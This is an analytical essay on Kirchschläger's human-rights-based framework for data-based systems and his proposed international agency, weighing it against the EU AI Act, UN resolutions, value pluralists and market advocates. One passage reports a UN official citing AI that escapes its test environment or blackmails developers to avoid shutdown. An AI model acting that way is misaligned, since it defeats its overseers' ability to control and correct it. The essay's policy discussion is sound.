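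The rule of "no violation for any benefit" is still right for rights that allow no balancing, such as freedom from torture and slavery. It also stops a company or a ministry from treating a finding against it as a cost to set against revenue. Kirchschläger's larger contribution is his demand that someone examine a system before it affects anyone. The SyRI law was six years old when the court struck it down.

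### An agency that can switch systems off

The proposed UN agency, the IDA, would ban systems that violate human rights. Kirchschläger sets out its powers in *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* (2024). The agency could permit or prohibit research and development projects, decide which systems reach the market, send inspectors and demand operating records. If a state or company did not correct a problem within a reasonable time, the agency could impose fines and call for the system to be disconnected.

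Market approval alone would not have covered SyRI, because the Dutch government ran the system itself and it was never sold. The agency could have examined SyRI under its power to inspect systems in use, if the Netherlands had joined and let the inspectors in.

The comparison with medicines is hard to reconcile with the rule against offsetting. Regulators approve a cancer drug that seriously harms some patients if its benefits outweigh its risks, but Kirchschläger rejects this reasoning for data-based systems. He could reply that patients consent to the side effects, so nobody violates their rights, but people in a neighbourhood under surveillance have not consented. And if "every single violation" keeps a product off the market, a regulator could hardly approve any system with millions of users, since some of them will suffer an unlawful leak of their data. The IDA would need a standard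 for acceptable risk, which the rule against offsetting doesn't provide.

Kirchschläger models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he credits with "teeth". The clause on inspectors closely follows the IAEA's statute and would give them access at all times to all places and data, and to anyone whose occupation involves data-based systems. A fairly small number of people work with nuclear material, but a large part of the working population now works with AI, and such wide access to their data would itself need to pass the proportionality test.

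The IAEA also has less enforcement power than he suggests. It checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but it cannot fine them, and it did not prevent North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006. The IDA would report offenders to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Its fines on companies would be a percentage of profit before tax, so a company running at a loss might pay nothing. The AI Act avoids this problem by basing fines on turnover.

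Kirchschläger's other precedent, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is better. It banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, despite resistance from companies that wanted to sell them, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The treaty shows that states can take a profitable product off the world market. The comparison with data-based systems is limited, however, because industry found substitutes for the chemicals, and because more of a chemical has to be made for each sale, whereas anyone can copy a computer file.

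Copying also undermines Kirchschläger's claim that any system can technically be stopped. He argues that a data-based system needs electricity and a connection for its data, so someone can always cut one or the other, and that every system leaves data traces that identify who is responsible. This is roughly true of a chatbot that runs in a company's data centre, but false of models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are free to download. Someone with the file can run the model offline on their own computer without leaving any trace that an inspector could find. To cut the power, the IDA would first have to find every computer with a copy.

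Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an image model that its developers had released for anyone to download in August 2022. A regulator could have closed Lensa in a day, but the model would have remained on thousands of private computers. The EU's new ban takes account of this. A provider's duties when people get round its safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. The ban also covers people who use a system to make the prohibited images.

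### What governments have agreed to prohibit

The AI Act is the closest existing law to what Kirchschläger wants. Besides the two bans of December 2026, it prohibits:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, or exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability to do so;
- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases;
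- recognising emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- inferring traits such as race or political opinions from biometric data;
- real-time face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions.

The exceptions let police use face recognition, for instance, to look for abducted people or prevent an imminent terrorist attack. Legislators decided that some benefits justify intruding on everyone's privacy. Kirchschläger would have to call this either a mistake or a proportionate limit on the right to privacy.

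A system like SyRI would probably count as "high-risk" under the Act, which means that it is legal if it meets certain requirements. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and the deadline for systems intended for public authorities is August 2030.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI contains no list of bans. Each state that ratifies it must assess for itself whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights. The convention's rules cover public authorities and companies acting for them, but a state may choose different ways to address the risks from other private companies, which are the ones Kirchschläger worries about most.

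At the UN, states have come close to his rule without making it binding. A General Assembly resolution of March 2024 calls on states not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. ICNL, which works on civil society law, cites the resolution to show that prohibitions are not radical. The Human Rights Council was more cautious in 2023. Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital-rights group, had pushed for a red line against systems incompatible with human rights law, but the Council's final text only acknowledged that some applications present an "unacceptable risk".

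On 6 October 2026, the Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, calls it the first detailed Council resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. The Council asks states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to take "appropriate measures" against harm, with allowance for different national contexts. Shany welcomes the resolution but finds that it "falls short in several ways". His earlier *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025) makes the case for a more ambitious plan, an international AI bill of human rights. For Kirchschläger's purposes, the resolution's main weakness is that it is not binding.

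Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked for more when he addressed the Council that September. He called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what AI must never do, with independent verification, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, as "too powerful". The Next Web points out that these examples concern what a system is able to do, whereas the AI Act's bans all concern what people do to others with AI.

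This difference also matters for HRBDS, because a model that escapes from a test may not have violated anyone's rights yet, so a ban on violations would come too late. Kirchschläger's agency could still prohibit research projects, but it would be acting on a risk. It would have to judge how likely and how serious the harm is, and the rule against offsetting provides no way to do that.

### What the endorsements support

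Kirchschläger lists prominent supporters of HRBDS and the IDA. Their words often support only part of the plan:

| Supporter | A new agency? | Human rights as the basis? |
|---|---|---|
| The Elders, a group of former world leaders (2023) | Yes, an AI safety agency created by treaty | In part: AI should be used consistently with human rights treaties |
| António Guterres, UN Secretary-General (2023) | Yes, inspired by the IAEA | Not in the words he quotes |
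| Volker Türk (2023) | Only a UN role in "convening" and "advising" | Yes |
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI (2023) | Yes, like the IAEA, for technical concerns | Not in the words he quotes |
| The Dalai Lama (2025) | Yes, the IDA by name | Yes, HRBDS by name |

Only the Dalai Lama clearly endorses both halves, and Kirchschläger cites the IDA campaign's own material for this. He also names Pope Francis, who asked for a binding international treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024. Such a treaty would give an agency a legal basis, though Francis does not propose an agency like the IDA in the message.

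Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the weakest example on the list. Kirchschläger writes that Altman called for the IDA at the World Economic Forum in 2024. In a May 2023 post with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, Altman had described the agency he wanted. It would inspect the most powerful systems, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and focus on risks to humanity's existence. It would leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Kirchschläger's agency would have to answer many of those questions for the whole world, because freedom of expression is a human right.

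## Objections from value pluralists and defenders of markets

Scholars have published little criticism of Kirchschläger by name, and most of it is in book reviews. Besides Das, Claudia Paganini reviewed *Digital Transformation and Ethics* for the German journal *Communicatio Socialis*, in *Peter G. Kirchschlaeger* (2022). Hendrik Klinge, a theologian at Wuppertal, discusses a different text, Kirchschläger's chapter on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. In *Theologie als Hashtag* (2022), he calls the chapter brilliant in several respects but objects that Kirchschläger never says what its theological point is. The objection is fair, since Kirchschläger is a professor of theological ethics. But he wants a justification of human rights that non-believers can share, and they would not accept a theological premise.

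The critics below write about technology regulation or human-rights approaches to AI in general. Their objections apply to Kirchschläger only where he holds the view they attack.

### When rights conflict

Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, which can conflict, and that no single ranking settles these conflicts. The best-known, the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin, argued that people often have to give up some liberty to get more equality, and that this is a real loss. But he also thought there are things nobody may do to a human being. A pluralist can therefore accept Kirchschläger's claim that human rights are a minimum that protects diversity, but a difficulty arises when two of those rights conflict.

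Cansu Canca, a philosopher who directs the AI Ethics Lab, gives the example in *AI & Global Governance* (2019) of hospitals using AI to diagnose illnesses faster and more accurately. This would serve the right to life, but developers need patients' data to build such tools, which burdens the right to privacy. If engineers can build the tool without invading anyone's privacy, it will be acceptable under every moral theory. If they can't, and patients are dying in the meantime, the Universal Declaration does not help, because it lists both rights without ranking them. Canca thinks ethical theories at least offer ways to proceed. A utilitarian would look for the least overall harm, a Kantian would ask what privacy requires once names are removed from the data, and a theorist of social justice would ask which groups gain and which lose.

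This is true of the Declaration, but human rights law has developed considerably since 1948. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists some rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency, including life and freedom from torture but not privacy. That is a partial ranking, though it doesn't settle whether a hospital may use its archive. In everyday conflicts, courts can apply the proportionality test, and legislators can write compromises. The EU's 2025 law on health data will let researchers apply to use patients' records without asking each patient, but they must work inside a secure system and patients can opt out.

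Canca's objection applies again within the proportionality test, because deciding whether a burden is excessive is partly a moral judgement for the judges. Chatham House, the London policy institute, holds that ethics and human rights are complementary and that neither can replace the other. Kirchschläger has no reason to disagree, since he derives human rights from ethics and calls them its minimum. Ethics does not settle the matter by itself either, because Canca's utilitarian and her Kantian may give the hospital opposite advice. A court, however, has to reach a decision and give its reasons, and the losing side can often appeal.

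The conflict is harder to resolve under Kirchschläger's rule that no benefit can excuse a rights violation. The rule works when a right conflicts with profit or convenience, but in the hospital case there is arguably a right on each side. Shany points out that people could claim access to a better-than-human AI service as part of their right to the highest attainable standard of health or to share in the benefits of scientific progress. If that claim is valid, the hospital violates a right whichever way it decides, and the rule doesn't settle which choice to make.

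### Harms that nobody can sue over

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, distinguishes three kinds of harm using the example of a biased face-recognition system. The system harms an individual when it leads to discrimination against her because of her skin colour. The harms to everyone in her position add up to a collective harm. The system also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

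Smuha argues that individual rights often fail to protect such interests, for three reasons. People may not know that a system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it (the "knowledge gap"). They may know about the harm but find it too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit (the "threshold problem"). Or they may have agreed to the practice because they benefit from it (the "egocentrism problem"). For example, someone who lets an app collect her data in return for a free service may help a campaign manipulate other voters who did not agree to this.

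She does not reject human rights. In an earlier paper, summarised in The Living Library's *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*, she rejects the criticisms that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. On individualism, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), she replies that society gains when its members are free, healthy and well educated. That is plausible, but it does not help with losses that are tiny or invisible for each person but serious for everyone together, which her later paper addresses.

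Her remedies come from environmental law. Authorities would have to assess a system's effects on society and let the public comment, independent bodies would monitor those effects, and people could go to court without proving personal harm. Dutch law already allowed something similar in the SyRI case, where civil-rights groups could sue without showing that the system had flagged one of their members. Shany likewise considers enforcement that depends on individual victims largely ineffective against AI harms, because these harms are dispersed and hard to see.

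Kirchschläger's agency would answer much of this objection, since its inspectors would not have to wait for a complaint. It is less clear what they should look for. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade agency, warns in *Collective Societal Risks* that lawful AI systems can have cumulative effects on society that EU rules miss. Suppose a news feed makes each of its fifty million readers slightly more hostile to political opponents. Kirchschläger would worry about this, but an inspector would struggle to name a person whose rights the feed had violated. The right to vote in genuine elections might cover extreme cases. For the rest, HRBDS would need a standard for harm to institutions, which is hard to derive from a list of individual rights.

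### Ubuntu and the charge of Western bias

Sabelo Mhlambi bases his criticism on ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that Mhlambi wants to replace the belief that rationality makes someone a person with the view that relationships do. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) adds that he regards the harms of automated decision-making as violations of this relational personhood. In his subtitle, he calls ubuntu an "Ethical and Human Rights Framework", so he is proposing a different foundation for human rights rather than their abolition.

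Kirchschläger's argument from vulnerability starts with one person reflecting on her own life and what might happen to it. He says that human rights are not anchored in any culture, but someone who thinks that a person only exists through others may find the argument's starting point culturally specific, even if she accepts every human right.

Philosophers who know ubuntu well disagree about whether it could do better. Metz builds a moral theory from ubuntu and argues that the theory gives human rights a promising foundation while taking individual liberty seriously. Oyowe replies that individual freedom cannot be secure in a theory whose most basic value is communal harmony, and that Metz has to change the theory so much to make room for freedom that it is hardly ubuntu any more. Kirchschläger's individual starting point at least avoids this problem, because it does not let the community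 override the individual.

A common reply to the charge of Western bias is that governments everywhere have accepted human rights. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* notes that every country belongs to at least some UN human rights treaties and has to defend its record before UN bodies. That is a good reason to use human rights in international negotiations, but it doesn't show that the people of those countries share the underlying morality, because governments sign treaties for many reasons. The 1948 vote on the Universal Declaration is even weaker evidence, since most of Africa was under colonial rule and only three of the 48 states that voted for it were African.

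In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher of technology Pak-Hang Wong warns that a government or company can use culture as an excuse by saying that the local culture doesn't value privacy, or that it values something else more, such as a strong state. Kirchschläger gives a Swiss example of such an excuse, in which men defended their monopoly on voting as a national tradition. But Wong also criticises supporters of human rights in AI governance for neglecting culture. He thinks they need local values for both philosophical and practical reasons, because a theory of universal rights has to explain what role culture plays, and because people are more likely to honour rights that they can connect with what they already believe. Kirchschläger's claim that human rights protect diversity is a better response to the use of culture as an excuse than to this criticism.

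### New Zealand joins rights to a treaty

The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) tries to combine universal rights with a local tradition by basing AI governance on both human rights and Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Māori text of the treaty that Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. It recommends a national strategy for digital infrastructure and a national method of risk assessment. Both should give Māori a real say in how systems work and respect Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about themselves. The commission is independent, and the government does not have to follow its recommendations.

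Much of this fits Kirchschläger's idea of a minimum, because a country can add local duties to universal rights. But the commission also describes human rights as "both individual and collective", and one of his criteria for a human right is that a person holds it independently of any group. Māori data sovereignty would not meet that criterion. Neither would several rights that are already part of human rights law through the African Charter of 1981, which binds almost every African state and gives whole peoples a right to development and to a satisfactory environment.

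The two kinds of right can also conflict. Suppose a hospital wants to train a diagnostic model on Māori patients' records, and most of the patients agree but their tribe objects. Kirchschläger's criterion favours the patients. The tribe could answer that the model will affect members who never consented, which is Smuha's egocentrism problem again. Who resolves such conflicts is probably as important as which rights are on the list.

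### What prior approval costs

Defenders of markets object more to Kirchschläger's demand for permission in advance than to the content of human rights. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer calls the alternative "permissionless innovation" in his book of that name. He argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. HRBDS instead includes a precautionary approach, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

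Medicines, Kirchschläger's favourite comparison, provide evidence for both sides. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a new drug works. The economist Sam Peltzman found that about 40 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade or so before the law, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The law did not cause all of that fall, since the number had begun to drop earlier, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Still, delay does real harm to patients who might have lived if a drug had arrived earlier, and hardly anyone can identify them afterwards.

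The thalidomide disaster supports requiring approval. A West German company sold the drug as a sedative from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an official at the drug regulator, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. She was applying an older, lighter law that required only a safety check, whereas the drop that Peltzman measured followed the later, stricter law. The benefits and drawbacks of approval therefore depend a lot on what the regulator requires, and HRBDS requires a great deal.

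The other complaint is that requiring approval favours large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over many customers. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase against a plan by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to require outside testing and let the government block risky training (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good, but they are a reason to check who would benefit. Kirchschläger cites support from Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman in favour of his agency, but Sacks would probably see that support as a warning of regulatory capture.

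### Do rights and precise rules help innovation?

Kirchschläger replies that human rights encourage innovation because they protect people's freedom to think, speak and find information. He also expects regulation to bring economic advantages if it is precise, has clear goals and is strictly enforced. The point about freedom is sound, but it supports a free society in general, and freedom of thought doesn't lower a researcher's cost of getting a product approved.

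The argument from precise rules is more promising. In *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026), Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, says that companies may hold back when they don't know what they are liable for, so clear rules can help them. Lund adds that rules can do real damage if they are too prescriptive or if they duplicate or contradict other rules. HRBDS is not yet as precise as Kirchschläger says rules should be, because it includes no way to measure compliance.

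The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the nearest thing to a large experiment in giving people enforceable rights over their data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimate that in the long run the law reduces both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

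These large effects are awkward for Kirchschläger. He could reply that apps deserved to go if their developers withdrew them rather than protect users' data. That may be true of many that disappeared, but it is hard to believe that half of all new apps would have violated somebody's rights. However, the study relies heavily on comparing the same store before and after the law, so other changes in 2018 may account for part of the result, and its estimate of what consumers lost does not include what they gained in privacy.

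Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tested the claim about large firms in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites had cut their use of these companies by 15% for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest companies, so concentration rose by 17%, mainly benefiting Google and Facebook. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

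In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, gives the best argument against the claim that digital regulation explains why Europe has produced so few large technology companies. She blames a fragmented market, a shortage of investment capital, harsh bankruptcy laws, a culture that punishes failure, and difficulty attracting foreign talent. The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were already very large when the GDPR took effect.

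Bradford and Janssen and her colleagues can all be right, because they answer different questions. The GDPR may have deprived Europeans of many small apps without being the reason Europe has no Google. Neither finding is strong evidence about Kirchschläger's plan, because the GDPR did not require app makers to get prior approval. But if the number of new apps halved even without that requirement, it would be optimistic to expect a law that requires prior approval to do no harm.

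Companies can also move their investment to countries with looser rules. Mulrenan reports that Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, threatened in April 2026 to redirect €1 billion of investment in industrial AI to the United States and China unless the EU eased its rules. Companies have every reason to exaggerate such threats, but this one shows why Kirchschläger insists on global rules. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* also argues that human rights law has the advantage of being able to address companies' search for lenient countries. It can do so only if those countries join.

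### Is liability after harm enough?

Thierer would rely mostly on the courts. If a product injures people, they can sue, and the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful. Useful products don't have to wait for approval, and judges learn about real harms instead of guessing at possible ones.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works better than regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their products' risks than a regulator does, and its running costs are low because courts act only when something goes wrong. It works badly when the company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. AI developers know their systems best, which favours liability. But Smuha's knowledge gap and threshold problem are reasons why victims don't sue, and the operators of "undressing" websites often hide who they are.

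The law also has to recognise the harm. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, including AI. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for an invasion of privacy or discrimination alone. Victims of those harms have to use other laws, and the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

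Even good liability law comes too late for some people. The maker of thalidomide agreed in 1970 to pay 100 million marks in compensation, nine years after it had withdrawn the drug. The money could help the children whom the drug had injured, but it could not undo their injuries. Similarly, no court can recall sexualised pictures of a child once they have spread.

### Where the sides part

Most of the pluralists discussed here accept some minimum of human rights. They disagree with Kirchschläger on two questions that his appeal to diversity does not settle: whether that minimum is enough to resolve hard cases without further moral judgement, and whether a people can hold rights of its own that individual members cannot waive.

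Kirchschläger and defenders of markets disagree about which regulatory mistakes are worse. A regulator can let a harmful product through or hold a useful one back. Kirchschläger considers the people whom the harmful product injures but says little about those who needed the useful one. Thierer worries most about the second group, because he trusts that society can repair most harms later. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of the damage is reversible, a factual question that nobody can answer for AI as a whole. A wrong film recommendation wastes an evening, and a court can order a bank to reconsider a loan. The case for checking before release is much stronger for an image generator that sexualises children, and a defender of markets could accept it there without accepting it for everything else.
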